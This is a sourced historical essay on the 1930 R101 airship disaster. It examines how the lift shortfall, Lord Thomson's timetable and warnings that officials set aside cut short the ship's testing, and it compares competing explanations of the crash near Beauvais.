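# The R101 airship disaster as a precedent for prestige and deadlines overriding testing

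## What was the R101, and why did Britain build it?

The R101 was a British government airship that crashed near Beauvais, in northern France, shortly after two in the morning on 5 October 1930, during its first flight to India. It struck the ground slowly, but its hydrogen caught fire, and 48 of the 54 people aboard died. One of them was Lord Thomson, the Secretary of State for Air, who six years earlier had started the programme that produced the ship.

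### How a rigid airship flies

An airship floats because its gas weighs less than the air it displaces. A rigid airship holds its shape with a metal frame rather than gas pressure. *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015) describes how builders assembled one. They set ring-shaped frames upright along the length of the ship and joined each ring to the next with lengthwise girders. Each space between two rings, called a bay, held a gasbag, a separate cell of hydrogen shaped rather like a round cheese. A harness of wires kept the bag in position and passed its lift to the frame. A fabric outer cover, painted with a tightening varnish called dope, went over the whole frame to keep out the weather and give the air a smooth surface to flow over. The R101's passengers lived inside the hull. Its engines hung outside in separate cars, each with an engineer who took orders by telegraph from the control car.

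The crew could make the ship lighter by dropping water ballast, or heavier by releasing hydrogen, which they could not replace in the air. They could also point the nose up or down with the elevators, the movable surfaces on the tail. When the engines drive a slightly nose-up ship forward, the air pushing against the hull adds to the lift of the gas. A "heavy" ship, one that weighs more than its gas can lift, needs this dynamic lift to hold its height. It sinks if it slows down, so its crew cannot stop the engines and float while they make repairs. Rain soaking into the cover or a leak in the gasbags can make a ship heavy during a flight.

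The R101 also could not climb high to gain more clearance above the ground. An airship's gas expands as the surrounding air thins, so full gasbags have to vent above a certain height. The R101's most efficient maximum height was about 1,500 feet, roughly twice its own length.

In the R101, a thousand cubic feet of hydrogen lifted about 68 pounds, so every extra ton of girder, engine or furniture needed about 33,000 cubic feet of gas to carry it. The total, or gross, lift minus the weight of the ship itself is the disposable lift. This has to carry the fuel, ballast, crew, stores, passengers and mail, so a few tons more or less could decide whether a long flight was possible.

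### The scheme of 1924

Airships were a reasonable choice for long-distance travel in the early 1920s. Aeroplanes had a range of 300 to 500 miles, flew only by day and had very unreliable engines. Davison counts only three people who had crossed the Atlantic non-stop by aeroplane by 1927, compared with more than a hundred by rigid airship. The British government wanted faster links with India, Canada, Australia and South Africa, and also saw military uses for airships. In July 1923, a Conservative government accepted in principle a plan by Dennistoun Burney, a naval officer and Member of Parliament, for six large airships that would fly to India twice a week (Hansard, 1923). Burney's Airship Guarantee Company, a subsidiary of the engineering firm Vickers, would build them with heavy public subsidies.

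A Labour government took office in January 1924 and rejected the plan. The Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, told the Commons on 14 May that it would create a virtual monopoly and had financial and technical faults (Hansard, 1924). The government replaced it with the Imperial Airship Scheme, which the Cabinet had approved a week before his statement, according to *Flight Testing the Titanic* (Gratton, 2015). The Air Ministry would carry out research with an existing airship, build bases on the route to India, and construct a new ship of 5 million cubic feet at Cardington in Bedfordshire. Burney's company would get the first offer of a contract for a second ship. MacDonald put the net cost at £1.2 million over three years. The scheme eventually cost about £2.4 million, and neither ship flew until late 1929.

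Thomson defended the scheme in the House of Lords on 21 May, largely on grounds of safety, in a debate also printed in Hansard (1924). He called a list of recent airships and their fates tragic reading. The R38 had broken up over the Humber in 1921 with many of the country's leading airship experts aboard. People hoping for profit, he warned, "might have a tendency to rush through the experimental and non-remunerative stages". He argued that the state therefore had to keep control, and said each ship would have a certificate of airworthiness. The Marquess of Salisbury, speaking for the previous government, worried instead that officials "naturally err upon the side of caution", which made them poor at experiment. He also pointed out that Burney would have received money for each stage only after the previous one had succeeded, and that if two ships were built at the same time, lessons from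 one could not be applied to the other.

Thomson's argument works only if a government department has no strong reasons of its own to hurry, and there was already some cause to doubt that. Five weeks before the debate, Sir Geoffrey Salmond, who ran supply and research at the Air Ministry, had written to Thomson about a quarrel with the Admiralty. The Admiralty would accept only a single ship, with Burney in charge at Cardington, and it had tried to discredit the Air Ministry's competence to design one. Salmond feared that "the prestige of the Department has now become involved". His minute, which Davison prints, shows that the ministry's reputation was tied to a ship of its own before anyone had designed one. It does not show that prestige decided the matter, since Thomson also had financial and technical objections to Burney's plan.

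### One specification, two ships

Both teams worked to the same specification. Each ship was to hold 5 million cubic feet of gas, carry up to 100 passengers, and cruise at 60 knots or more for 48 hours, giving it a range of 2,880 miles in still air. That was enough to reach India with one stop in Egypt. The ship itself was to weigh no more than 90 tons, a limit that a Member of Parliament cites from the R100's contract in Hansard (1929). The Air Ministry added military duties for the R101. In late 1924 Salmond wanted a ship that could scout for the navy, carry troops, serve as an ambulance and, after alteration, carry aeroplanes.

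The ministry ordered two airships so that it could compare two approaches and use the best of both in a later fleet. Vickers's subsidiary built the R100 at Howden in Yorkshire, at a fixed price and to a fairly conventional design. The Royal Airship Works, the ministry's own establishment at Cardington, built the R101 with as much innovation as possible. An official list of its new features has seventeen items, including stainless steel in the main girders, a new gasbag harness, new gas valves and diesel engines. Its rings were deep and stiff enough to need no wires across the middle.

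In 1926 staff at Cardington built a full-size copy of one bay to check the calculations. They fixed it to the door of the airship shed, hung weights from it, inflated a gasbag inside it and measured the strain in the girders. The strain they measured in the rings was no higher than calculated.

Thomson had hoped for "emulation" more than competition between the teams, but the ships soon acquired the nicknames "capitalist" and "socialist". The story of a bitter rivalry comes largely from Nevil Shute Norway, who led the R100's stress calculations and later became famous as the novelist Nevil Shute. *R 100*, a history of that ship on the Airships Online website, reports that recent research contradicts his story. Thomas Cave-Browne-Cave, who had charge of the R101's engines, called Norway's account unreliable, though he was hardly neutral either.

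### The people and the two approvals

Thomson was Air Minister for most of 1924 and again from June 1929. Wing Commander Reginald Colmore, the Director of Airship Development, reported to him through the Air Ministry's head of supply and research (Sir John Higgins until August 1930, then Hugh Dowding). The Air Ministry's *Notes on Officials and Officers* make Colmore responsible for all airship activities. Lieutenant-Colonel Vincent Richmond, his assistant director on the technical side, designed the R101. Squadron Leader Michael Rope, Richmond's assistant, devised the gasbag harness and the valves. Major George Herbert Scott, the assistant director for flying, had commanded the airship R34 on its double crossing of the Atlantic in 1919. Flight Lieutenant H. Carmichael Irwin was the R101's captain. Thomson, Colmore, Richmond, Rope, Scott and Irwin were all aboard the last flight and none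 survived, so the inquiry could not question the people who knew most.

For tests at home, the R101 needed only a Permit to Fly, a temporary permission renewed if the inspector on the spot recommended it. The permit that Inspector McWade of the Aeronautical Inspection Department handed to Colmore in June 1930 ran for one month. A flight abroad required a certificate of airworthiness, the formal approval that Thomson had promised the Lords. The ministry relied on two professors, Leonard Bairstow of Imperial College and A. J. Sutton Pippard of Bristol, for the engineering judgement behind the certificate. In November 1929 Pippard reported on the ship as first built, before anyone had altered the gasbag wiring or added to the hull. He praised the wiring and accepted the new ring design as sound.

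McWade and his department belonged to the Air Ministry, which also designed, built and owned the airship. The professors came closest to providing an outside check.

### The missing lift

Methods for estimating an airship's weight were still new, and the builders could not know the real figure until the complete ship was floating in its shed. In 1929 the R101 turned out to have a gross lift of 148.6 tons and a weight of 113.6 tons. That left 35 tons of disposable lift, where the specification had called for 60. *Report of the R. 101 inquiry* (Simon, Moore-Brabazon and Inglis, 1931), the report of the Simon inquiry, the public Court of Inquiry into the crash, gives these figures, and *Cause of the Loss of R.101* (1931), an article in the journal *Aircraft Engineering*, reprinted them.

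Crew, stores and ballast took about 18 tons, and fuel for 2,500 miles in still air took about 17. The R101 as first built could therefore lift itself, its crew and the fuel for one leg of the journey, but not passengers or the extra fuel needed for headwinds. It could not fly to India in that state, because hot air is thinner and gives less lift, and the estimated loss at Karachi was as much as 11 tons.

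Most of the shortfall came from excess weight. Davison cites an April 1931 report by a Major Teed that puts the deficit slightly lower, at 23.5 tons, of which only 3.4 tons came from the gas lifting less than expected. Richmond blamed the strength rules that followed the loss of the R38. He wrote in January 1930 that nobody could have foreseen how much weight they would add, and the hulls of the two new ships weighed almost the same. The passenger quarters added about 12 tons to each ship. Davison thinks that if everyone had accepted early on that these were prototypes with no passengers to carry, simpler facilities would have saved structural weight and left more space for gas. By late 1929 the decks were part of the structure and it was too late to remove them.

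The R101's engines were a handicap that the R100 did not share. The specification ruled out petrol engines for the tropics because petrol gives off flammable vapour at low temperatures. The R100's designers first tried to develop an engine that would burn hydrogen and kerosene. When its development lagged, the ministry exempted them from the rule and they fitted proven Rolls-Royce petrol engines. The R100 was then assigned the Atlantic route, which left India to the R101. The R101's five Beardmore diesels were still in development, and its complete power plant weighed over 17 tons, compared with under 9 in the R100.

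That comparison somewhat overstates the diesels' disadvantage, because they burned less fuel. An Air Ministry paper of September 1930 gives the fuel for 2,500 miles as 17 tons in the R101 and 23 in the R100. Engines and fuel together then come to about 34 tons in the R101 and 32 in the R100, so on the long flights for which the ministry had chosen them, the diesels added about two tons rather than eight. The deep rings may have mattered more. They took up room inside the hull, and the R101 began with some 260,000 cubic feet less gas than the R100, worth about eight tons of lift.

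Colmore reported the problem to Higgins on 18 November 1929 and proposed three remedies: take out equipment, let out the gasbags, and lengthen the ship. Ten days later Thomson agreed to all three, and asked that every effort be made to fly to India and back at the end of September 1930 with 55 tons of disposable lift. The table uses the Simon inquiry's figures. The two middle rows were calculated from the gains it gives for each change.

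| State of the ship | Gross lift (tons) | Weight of ship (tons) | Disposable lift (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 148.6 | 113.6 | 35.0 |
| After removing equipment | 148.6 | 111.3 | 37.3 |
| After letting out the wiring | 152.0 | 111.3 | 40.7 |
| After inserting the extra bay | 167.2 | 117.9 | 49.3 |

The easiest remedy was to remove equipment. Taking out the powered assistance for the rudders and elevators, along with many small fittings, saved 2.3 tons.

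Letting out the wiring gained 3.4 tons of lift with almost no work. Rope's wiring harness had held each gasbag well clear of the girders, partly because nobody could be sure of a full bag's shape. Once the bags proved to stay very close to the predicted shape, the clearance seemed unnecessary, and lengthening some of the wires let each bag expand into it. But the clearance had also kept the bags away from thousands of bolt ends and pins, which now began to rub holes in them.

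The extra bay was a much bigger job. In the summer of 1930 workers at Cardington separated the hull at its widest point and added a new 45-foot section with its own gasbag of 510,300 cubic feet. The bag lifted 15.2 tons, but the new section weighed 6.6, so the net gain was 8.6. Gratton puts the work at about 162,000 hours of design and 437,000 of manual labour. In January 1930 Robert Jones of the National Physical Laboratory, the state laboratory that had tested models of the R101, had told Rope that he expected the longer hull to be less stable.

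The rebuilt ship had 49.3 tons of disposable lift, nearly 6 tons less than Thomson had asked for and almost 11 short of the specification. Richmond had already concluded in January that an airship of this size, built to British rules, could not carry 100 passengers to the East all year round. He wrote that the answer was closer stopping places, larger ships, or both. In its press notes, *Flight of H.M. Airship R.101 to India*, the Air Ministry described the coming journey as experimental.

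## Did prestige and the timetable cut short the R101's testing?

The surviving papers show fairly clearly that the timetable left room for only one trial of the rebuilt R101, and that this trial ended early. They are much less clear about how far Thomson was to blame. He kept promising not to hurry anyone, and the officials who knew most about the ship's faults seem to have told him little about them.

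### Guests before trials

Thomson started asking for political flights on the day the R101 first flew, 14 October 1929. He wanted 100 MPs taken up to strengthen support for the programme. Noel Atherstone, the ship's first officer, objected in his diary, which Davison quotes. On 20 November he wrote that the R101 had not finished its trials, had no certificate of airworthiness and could not safely lift 12 tons of guests. He called the plan "a cheap and vulgar form of eyewash". Three days later, after the event, he recorded that parachutes and emergency rations had been removed from the ship to save weight.

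Atherstone made this complaint only in his private diary. He blamed the ministry for asking, but he also thought nobody in charge at Cardington had "the guts to put their foot down".

That autumn, caution could still take priority over the timetable. In October, the staff cancelled a planned full-speed trial because a gale was coming. Higgins wrote that it would have been "culpably foolish" to test the cover at that speed for the first time in a storm. Thomson had hoped to fly to India after Christmas, but in late November he agreed to wait for the rebuilding. Higgins then expected the lengthened ship to make "some further flying trials" before it left.

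### The warnings of June and July 1930

By June 1930 the R101's outer cover was splitting along the top. The airship flew anyway because it was due to appear at the Royal Air Force display at Hendon. According to Gratton, the political wish to show it there delayed the start of its rebuilding.

The flights did show that the ship lost lift quickly, and on 1 July Richmond found a very large number of holes in the gasbags. On the way home from Hendon, George Meager, the R100's first officer, dropped ballast to help a coxswain who was struggling to keep the ship level. Irwin thought this unnecessary, but Meager asked not to fly in the R101 again.

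The most striking warning about the cover came in a June 1930 memo to Richmond and Colmore, with five pages of measurements of both the R100 and the R101. Its author concluded that the limited evidence suggested "no margin of safety for flight in rough atmosphere", and asked them to consider whether "the need to fulfil public expectation" justified the risk of a long overseas flight. Davison's wording suggests that Higgins wrote it, but he also notes that nobody passed the memo up to the ministry, where Higgins worked. It is therefore more likely that someone at Cardington wrote it, plausibly Rope, who had separately suggested that tightening the cover to stop it flapping might be hiding a loss of strength. The memo went no further than Richmond and Colmore, and nobody quoted it at the inquiry.

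On 2 July Atherstone examined fabric that workers had just taken off the top of the ship. He found that it tore "just like paper" and wrote, again only for himself, that ordering the ship to fly with it had been "a totally unjustifiable risk".

The staff at Cardington did act on the problems with the cover. During the rebuilding, workers replaced most of it, leaving some of the original fabric at the nose and towards the tail. They had a reason to trust the old fabric at the nose, because it had been doped in place and the splits were in fabric doped before fitting. On 24 September Richmond discovered that a rubber solution used on the cover weakened it when combined with dope, and he ordered reinforcing strips over the affected places. But the wider question in the June memo, whether either ship should make a long flight at all, never reached the people who could have postponed one.

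On 3 July Inspector McWade wrote to the Air Ministry, for the attention of the director of his own inspection department, to warn about the chafing of the gasbags. Cardington was wrapping fabric round the bolts and pins to protect the bags. McWade accepted such padding in isolated cases, but thought it very unsatisfactory on this scale because the moving bags would work it loose. Damp padding might also hide corrosion underneath. Until someone dealt with the fault properly, he could not recommend extending the Permit to Fly or issuing "any further permit or certificate".

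Colmore replied on 8 July that padding was a satisfactory way to prevent holes. He was responsible for the ship, yet Davison writes that he and Higgins overruled the inspector's objection to it. Davison cites nothing to show that Thomson ever saw the letter.

Colmore's technical judgement did have some basis. Gratton puts the leakage at 50,000 to 90,000 cubic feet a day before the final rebuilding and 20,000 to 30,000 after it, which cut the daily loss of lift from roughly 1.5–2.7 tons to 0.6–0.9 tons. Davison thinks the padding brought the losses down to about the R100's level. But nobody had tested McWade's point about movement. That required a long flight in rough air, which the R101 had not made when it left for India.

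### A programme with no spare days

On 11 July Colmore told Higgins that he planned to have the ship complete by 22 September, with "no allowance in our programme to cover unforeseen delays". Thomson answered three days later that he would accept the latest delay as long as the R101 was ready to go in the last week of September, but added, "I must insist on the programme for the Indian flight being adhered to". He explained that he had made his plans accordingly.

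This is the clearest written evidence of personal pressure from Thomson. His dates left about a week for trials even if everything went well, and he insisted on them just after learning that the schedule had no slack.

Thomson's plans included the Imperial Conference in London, where leaders from across the Empire would discuss aviation among other things. According to Gratton, the R101 was to return before the conference ended. Gratton argues that Thomson also had a personal reason to arrive in India on time, because MacDonald had privately suggested that Thomson might become the next Viceroy. Sir John Simon alluded to this in a private letter after the inquiry. Thomson treated the flight as a state occasion. He brought food and drink for a banquet in Egypt and a Persian carpet weighing 149 pounds, while the crew had strict limits on their baggage.

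On 29 August Thomson, Colmore and the Secretary of the Air Ministry agreed to try to leave by 4 October, earlier if possible. Dowding succeeded Higgins just after this meeting. By his own account, he had no practical experience of airships. He said he thought it best to accept Colmore's advice when it seemed reasonable and to protect Colmore from outside pressure. Higgins had assured him that Colmore would never err on the side of rashness.

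### The trial and the certificate

Bad weather then kept the finished ship in its shed until 1 October. Irwin had planned a 24-hour flight with long periods at about 80 miles an hour, followed by a full structural inspection in the shed, but the R101 flew for 16 hours and 51 minutes. An oil cooler failed, so the crew could not run all five engines at full speed. Dowding was aboard, and Davison reports an allegation that the crew ended the flight early so that Dowding could attend a meeting. The inspection in the shed did not take place.

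The R101 had never made a full-speed run on all five engines. Before it was rebuilt, one engine was set permanently in reverse to slow the airship at the mooring mast. The rebuilding fitted engines that could run in either direction, so the trial flight that followed was the first chance to use all five for forward flight, and the only one before the airship left for India.

Opinions of the trial at Cardington differed. According to a letter written that month, a colleague who spoke to Scott and Rope before departure found Scott very confident and Rope "quite happy", apart from about a ton of missing lift. But T. S. D. Collins, who ran the office that calculated stresses in the ship, recalled many years later that Irwin and Rope both knew much more test flying was needed. Both accounts may be right, since Rope could have been satisfied with the trial and still wanted more.

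Major Teed judged in a later report that the trial was "no proof whatever" of how the R101 would behave at speed, for a long period, in rough weather. He had worked for the R100's builders and represented Irwin's widow at the inquiry, so he had an interest in the question. But the record supports him on this point, because the trial included no such flying.

The certificate of airworthiness was issued on 2 October, the day the trial ended. It rested largely on drawings, calculations and discussion. Professors Bairstow and Pippard had visited Cardington on 18 September, and Richmond believed he had satisfied them on everything except a new question about the loads on the ship if it pitched nose-down with one gasbag empty. He replied on 24 September that the pilot would have time to raise the nose before a bag emptied, so the only danger was flying suddenly into a vertical current of air. He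 admitted that "we have no reliable means for estimating the loading" from such a current. Davison quotes the professors' airworthiness report on the chafing of the gasbags, but that report is dated 7 April 1931, six months after the crash.

### The decision to leave

Colmore's directorate wanted to fuel the ship and leave at once. Irwin insisted on 24 hours for his crew to prepare and rest, and got them. Gratton thinks this was probably the limit of Irwin's authority. He describes most of the crew as exhausted after 14 days of continuous duty.

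The missing speed test was now left for the voyage. Dowding told the inquiry that he had instructed Colmore to run the engines at full power soon after leaving, while the ship could still turn back. Colmore's widow wrote to Simon that her husband had understood this as a suggestion, and that notes by Thomson's private secretary supported him. Dowding believed from the ship's radio messages that the crew never did the test.

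The R101 left its mast at 18.36 on 4 October. The four o'clock forecast for northern France had given winds of 20 to 30 miles an hour, cloud and local rain, so the ship did not leave in defiance of a severe storm forecast. A forecast of 40 to 50 miles an hour at 2,000 feet came just after it had left, while it was still near Bedford. Davison thinks Scott could have turned back then and waited 12 or 24 hours. This would have been difficult but, with hindsight, the right decision.

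Sir Peter Masefield's long history of the ship, *To Ride the Storm* (1982), also places the responsibility on Scott. Masefield believed Scott was drinking heavily by 1930, but this claim comes mainly from former Cardington staff speaking decades later, and Davison points out that Scott's signatures on that afternoon's weather papers are neat and consistent. Masefield also thought Thomson would have supported a 12-hour postponement. If he was right, the ship's officers had more freedom to wait than they used.

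### How much was Thomson's doing?

Simon's court concluded that the R101 would not have started that evening unless reasons of public policy had made it seem highly desirable. According to Papers Past's *R101 Enquiry*, a newspaper report of the public hearing on 6 November 1930, J. T. C. Moore-Brabazon asked whether Higgins would have ordered the start after one trial if he had put Thomson's "urgent pressure" out of his mind. Moore-Brabazon, a pioneer pilot and former MP, was one of Simon's two assessors.

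He was blunter in a private list headed "Blame", which Davison prints. The first item is "subordination of technical problems to political pressure". He thought the ship's many new devices needed long trials, but the ministry had "hustled" it off to India without the contract trials that the R100 had to pass. Higgins and Dowding had been unable to take a strong line, and Cardington had felt practically forced to do as Thomson wished. He wanted someone on the Air Council, the ministry's governing board, who was strong and independent enough to veto a project that was not technically ready.

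The published report, which Moore-Brabazon also signed, was gentler. In April 1931 he congratulated Simon, saying that they had made the position clear but "offended nobody". Teed also thought the report was not severe on anyone. Roderick Collar, who had worked on the inquiry's calculations, later told Masefield that Simon had deliberately avoided any criticism of the crew. This restraint was understandable because most of those concerned were dead, but it makes the report's mild language weak evidence that the court thought the pressure was mild.

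Thomson's own statements suggest that he did not put the timetable before safety. In autumn 1929 he told the press that nobody would put pressure on the technical staff while he was in charge, and that the policy was "safety first" and "safety second". In June 1930 he promised the Lords that there was no risk of the project "being rushed". Shortly before the flight he told Colmore, in a minuted instruction, not to be swayed by his impatience. Masefield held that Thomson wanted to press on but always relied on his officials' technical judgement.

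These promises were probably sincere, but they could work only if someone gave Thomson bad news. In July he had insisted on a date, and by October the officials had to either meet it or tell him that he could not go. The instruction to ignore Thomson's impatience also reminded Colmore of it. Still, it makes Colmore partly responsible, because he had formal permission to say no and, as far as the records show, did not use it.

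Pressure also came from others besides Thomson. In the Commons debate that followed MacDonald's *Statement by the Prime Minister* on 14 May 1931, Thomson's Conservative predecessor, Sir Samuel Hoare, recalled that almost every MP and member of the public had been "constantly demanding quick results". Hoare expected that he would have done much the same in Thomson's place. Simon told the House that anyone inclined to blame Thomson should first ask whether they had wanted quick results themselves.

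The R100's history supports this wider explanation. It flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930 without Thomson aboard, although the June memo had raised the same doubt about its cover. One of its gasbags had split in March, leaving a hole 20 feet long, and the cover leaked badly on the way home. Norway, the R100's chief stress calculator, wrote in 1933 that sending either ship on a long flight so early in its development had been imprudent on technical grounds, and that the R100 had got away with it.

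Historians have good reason to be careful with Norway's account of the R101. He belonged to the rival team, and he told the story most fully in his 1954 autobiography, more than twenty years after the crash. He also got things wrong. He complained that Cardington had spent £40,000 on a section of the ship and then scrapped it as unusable, but this was the 1926 test bay, which nobody had meant to fly. Masefield included him among the writers who spread myths about the R101. Norway's 1933 remark is more credible than most of what he wrote about it, because the remark also counts against his own ship.

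### Who could have refused?

Gratton, a flight-test specialist, compares the R101 programme with modern practice. He argues that competent people had serious concerns, but that officials softened them at each step up the hierarchy, until at most "an expression of mild concern" reached Thomson. He compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, though most of the R101's intermediate officials were aboard the airship. They may have kept bad news from their superiors, but they were confident enough in the ship to risk their own lives.

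One modern safeguard Gratton recommends is the "no-vote", which lets any member of a test team stop a flight. He doubts that it could have worked in the deferential Britain of 1930. Irwin was a flight lieutenant, and his passengers included the heads of his own organisation and the Air Minister. In July Higgins had said that captains should have full responsibility for their ships, but Irwin would have had to overrule all these superiors to exercise it on 4 October.

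McWade's letter was close to a vote against issuing the Permit to Fly, since it withheld the recommendation that the permit required. He had the courage to object and a formal procedure for doing it, but no rule stopped Colmore and Higgins from setting his refusal aside.

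## What brought the R101 down, and would more testing have prevented it?

The usual explanation is that the outer cover tore near the nose, the forward gasbags lost their hydrogen, and the ship became too heavy at the front to keep its height. Because nobody in the control car survived and the fire destroyed almost all of the cover and the gasbags, this explanation rests on survivors' memories, the shape of the wreck, and calculations that never quite matched the wreck.

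### The last minutes

The R101 crossed into France in continuous rain, against a wind of about 35 miles an hour. Davison considers this the worst weather that any British rigid airship had met over land. The rear engine had been out of action for a total of nearly four hours but was running again. At about ten o'clock Atherstone had taken the elevator wheel to bring the ship back up to 1,000 feet, and had told the coxswain not to let it go lower. Rope told Harry Leech, a foreman engineer, that the ship was rolling more than usual.

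At about one o'clock Irwin looked into the smoking room and told Leech only that the rear engine was still running well. The watch changed at two, and the men going off duty went to bed. The Simon inquiry inferred that nothing serious was yet wrong, because a worried captain would have kept them standing by. Maurice Steff, the second officer, became officer of the watch, and a fresh height coxswain took over the elevator wheel.

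The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry* (1931) gives the court's summary of evidence from the six people who lived to testify. A few minutes after two, the nose dropped into a long, steep dive that lasted perhaps half a minute. It threw engineers off balance and sent the smoking-room furniture sliding into the forward wall. The ship then came roughly level for less than a minute, long enough for Leech to pick up some glasses and a siphon and put them back on the table.

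During this pause someone sent a rigger, Sam Church, forward to release half a ton of water from the nose by hand. The chief coxswain, George Hunt, walked back to the crew's quarters and said, "We are down, lads." Arthur Disley, the electrician, heard him before the second dive began, so the men in the control car already knew that the ship would come to earth. They ordered the engines slowed. The survivors differ slightly on when this order came, probably because the control car had to signal the engine cars one after another, each by its own telegraph.

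The second dive was short. The ship hit the ground nose first, with what one survivor called a "crunch", and moved forward another 60 feet. Leech was not even shaken, but within two seconds he saw a flash of fire above the control car. Davison thinks petrol vapour from a starting engine caught fire first, followed by flares that ignite when wet, which a broken water pipe may have soaked. Hot engines and electrical sparks are also possible causes. Without the fire, most of those aboard would probably have survived.

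### How the inquiry reached its answer

Simon, Moore-Brabazon and the other assessor, the engineer Professor C. E. Inglis, heard 42 witnesses over ten days. They then waited while Professor Bairstow and the National Physical Laboratory studied the ship's movements, and sat for three more days to hear the results. The court later asked the laboratory for further experiments to establish the cause more definitely. On 25 February 1931 a minister told the Commons that these were unfinished but that most of the report was already in print (Hansard, 1931), so the court had presumably settled much of its explanation by then.

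The laboratory put a model of the R101 in a wind tunnel and measured the forces on it at different angles of the hull and elevators. These forces grow with the square of the airspeed, so the staff could scale them up to the real ship at any speed. They chose a starting height and speed, assumed some loss of gas, and calculated how the ship would have moved over the next second or two. They repeated the calculation from each result until the ship reached the ground. They did this with a 20-inch slide rule and graph paper, for about fifteen combinations of gas loss, elevator movement, engine power and dropped ballast.

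The court reached its conclusion largely by elimination. According to the United Press Association's *The Airship Disaster*, a cable summarising the report, the court ruled out a structural break-up, a failure of the controls and incompetence by the crew. It thought the weather had contributed but could not by itself explain the crash. Inglis had also calculated that a gasbag's centre of gravity could hardly move more than three feet, which counted against a popular theory that the bags had surged forward inside the hull.

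The remaining explanation was a loss of gas in the front of the ship, probably a slow leak followed by a sudden, much larger escape. The court thought it very probable that the cover had ripped and exposed a gasbag to the wind, but accepted that nobody could ever be certain how the gas got out. The evidence for a rip is circumstantial. The nose still had its old fabric, and the ventilation holes that let in air there to keep the cover taut also let in rain. Investigators found enough fabric on the tail to show that the cover had not stripped off there in flight, but they had no comparable evidence from the nose.

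The press liked the report. The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931) found its reasoning convincing, and *The Lessons of R.101* (1931), in the journal *Aircraft Engineering*, called the conclusion inevitable. But the court argued by elimination, so its conclusion depends on its reasons for rejecting each alternative, and its reason for ruling out a control failure has since been disputed.

### The angle of impact

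Investigators concluded from the wreck that the R101 had struck the ground 15 to 25 degrees nose down. The only close witness, a poacher named Rabouille who was about 300 yards away, set a model to the angle he remembered, which measured 28 degrees. The laboratory's calculated path was much flatter. Lawton (2018), in *Control, Response and Crash of HMA R.101*, reran the laboratory's equations with the same wind-tunnel measurements, but assumed that an elevator cable had broken. The table compares the two sets of results for three possible heights before the first dive. The ground at the crash site is 270 feet above sea level.

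| Height before the first dive | Height lost | Laboratory's angle at impact | Lawton's angle at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 730 ft | 8° nose down | 26.0° nose down |
| 1,200 ft | 930 ft | almost level | 25.8° nose down |
| 1,500 ft | 1,230 ft | about 4° nose down | 22.6° nose down |

The court thought the most likely height was 1,200 feet, where the laboratory's path fits worst. The mismatch remained even though the staff had assumed a downward gust, which improved the fit, and had also assumed that some escaped hydrogen was trapped under the cover, ran back and lifted the tail. The court was still satisfied that the plotted course agreed closely with events.

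The laboratory's own staff were less sure. One of their two technical reports of May 1931 concluded that "some additional assumptions other than loss of gas should be sought". Lawton takes this as their verdict on the calculated descent, but Davison attributes the sentence to the report that dealt mainly with steady flight. If Davison is right, the staff may have had the gust and the trapped hydrogen in mind, and the remark is less of a dissent than Lawton suggests, though the calculated angle is still wrong.

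The ship should also have been able to survive losing gas at the nose. The two foremost gasbags, which were connected, provided only about 4 of the ship's 167 tons of lift. Lawton calculates that with both empty, and the ship another 4.5 tons heavy, it could still have flown level at about 45 miles an hour. It could also have lost any one of the other bags, except three towards the tail.

This had happened to a real airship in 1921, when a rigger on the R33 fell through a leaking gasbag, which emptied rapidly. The ship dropped about 500 feet, tail first. The crew put the elevators hard down, increased engine speed, dropped ballast from the stern and flew home. But they had started at about 2,000 feet, which gave them far more room than the R101 had.

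### A broken elevator cable

The court knew that investigators had found the R101's elevator cable broken. The break was brittle, meaning the steel had snapped without stretching first. Tests showed that a hydrogen flame could make the cable break this way, so the court concluded that it had broken in the fire after the crash.

Lawton thinks the elevator cable broke in the air, while the elevators were fully up. On impact the hull crumpled by 81 feet, and the control room moved about 45 feet towards the tail. If the cable had still been whole, this would have slackened it and let the elevators drop from fully up to fully down, pulling up to 13 feet of cable off a drum near the tail. But investigators found the cable on that drum complete.

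His reconstruction begins with the ship cruising at 61 miles an hour and 4.2 tons heavy, an estimate by the R100's captain, Ralph Booth. The cover tears, which adds drag, and the two foremost gasbags lose 3.8 tons of lift in ten seconds. Because they are 294 feet forward of the ship's centre of buoyancy, the loss pulls the nose down with a turning force of about 1,100 ton-feet. After 40 seconds the ship has sunk about 250 feet and the coxswain starts to raise the elevators. They reach their limit after 86 seconds. By then the ship has lost some 500 feet and is pulling out of the dive, but the cable then breaks.

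No longer able to steer up or down, the crew drop 13.5 tons of fuel and ballast and stop four of the five engines. The ship keeps climbing briefly, then loses speed and dives into the ground at 22 to 26 degrees. Its airspeed at impact is about 31 miles an hour, close to the speed of the headwind, so it is barely moving over the ground, which fits the soft landing the survivors described.

On these figures the ship was about 5.5 tons lighter than air when it made its final dive. An airship can dive even when it is lighter than air, because if it is moving with its nose down, air presses on its back and forces it lower. In 1931 the laboratory also found the last dive easier to explain if the crew had dropped ballast. But Davison points out that no survivor mentioned a large release of ballast. Lawton also allows only ten seconds for the release, although he writes that the crew had to empty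 the tanks one at a time.

A more serious difficulty is that the sources disagree about the position of the elevators in the wreck. Lawton writes that investigators found them fully down, while Davison writes that they were still fully up. If Davison is right, the elevators never dropped, and the intact drum can't be used to work out when the cable broke.

Lawton's theory has the advantage of using physical evidence and not requiring a gust. He had argued for it in *R101 Airship Disaster and the Broken Elevator Cable* (2017), where he assumed that gasbag 3 had burst. After Davison pointed out that the cover around the two bags in front of it was old, he assumed that those had burst instead, and the calculation again gave a steep impact. That makes the theory a serious possibility, but the disagreement about the elevators must be settled before anyone can call it the most likely.

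### A gust, leaking valves or chafed gasbags

Masefield and Alan Simpson, a professor at Bristol University, presented a different computer reconstruction in 1996. In their version, the cover splits a few minutes after two, and the crew repeatedly move the elevators to control the ship's height. A 12-second downward gust then forces the nose down and tears the three forward gasbags. The crew briefly level the ship, drop fuel and reduce power, but the ship hits the ground 18 degrees nose down.

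That is also within the range shown by the wreck, so the angle of impact can't be used to choose between this account and Lawton's. Masefield and Simpson have to make many more assumptions, and nobody recorded the gust. A gust is plausible, though. Rabouille said that a sudden one blew the ship down, and the Meteorological Office told Masefield in 1978 that turbulence over such rough ground would have been severe.

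Leaking gas valves are easier to rule out as the only cause. The R101's valves opened under very slight pressure and could leak when the ship rolled. Two members of the Cardington design office calculated that if the valves had opened fully on every one of the flight's 2,466 rolls, the ship would have lost 7.9 tons of lift. With more realistic rolling, the figure fell to 2.6 tons. The laboratory thought a loss of 13 tons would be needed to cause an unstoppable dive without some other failure.

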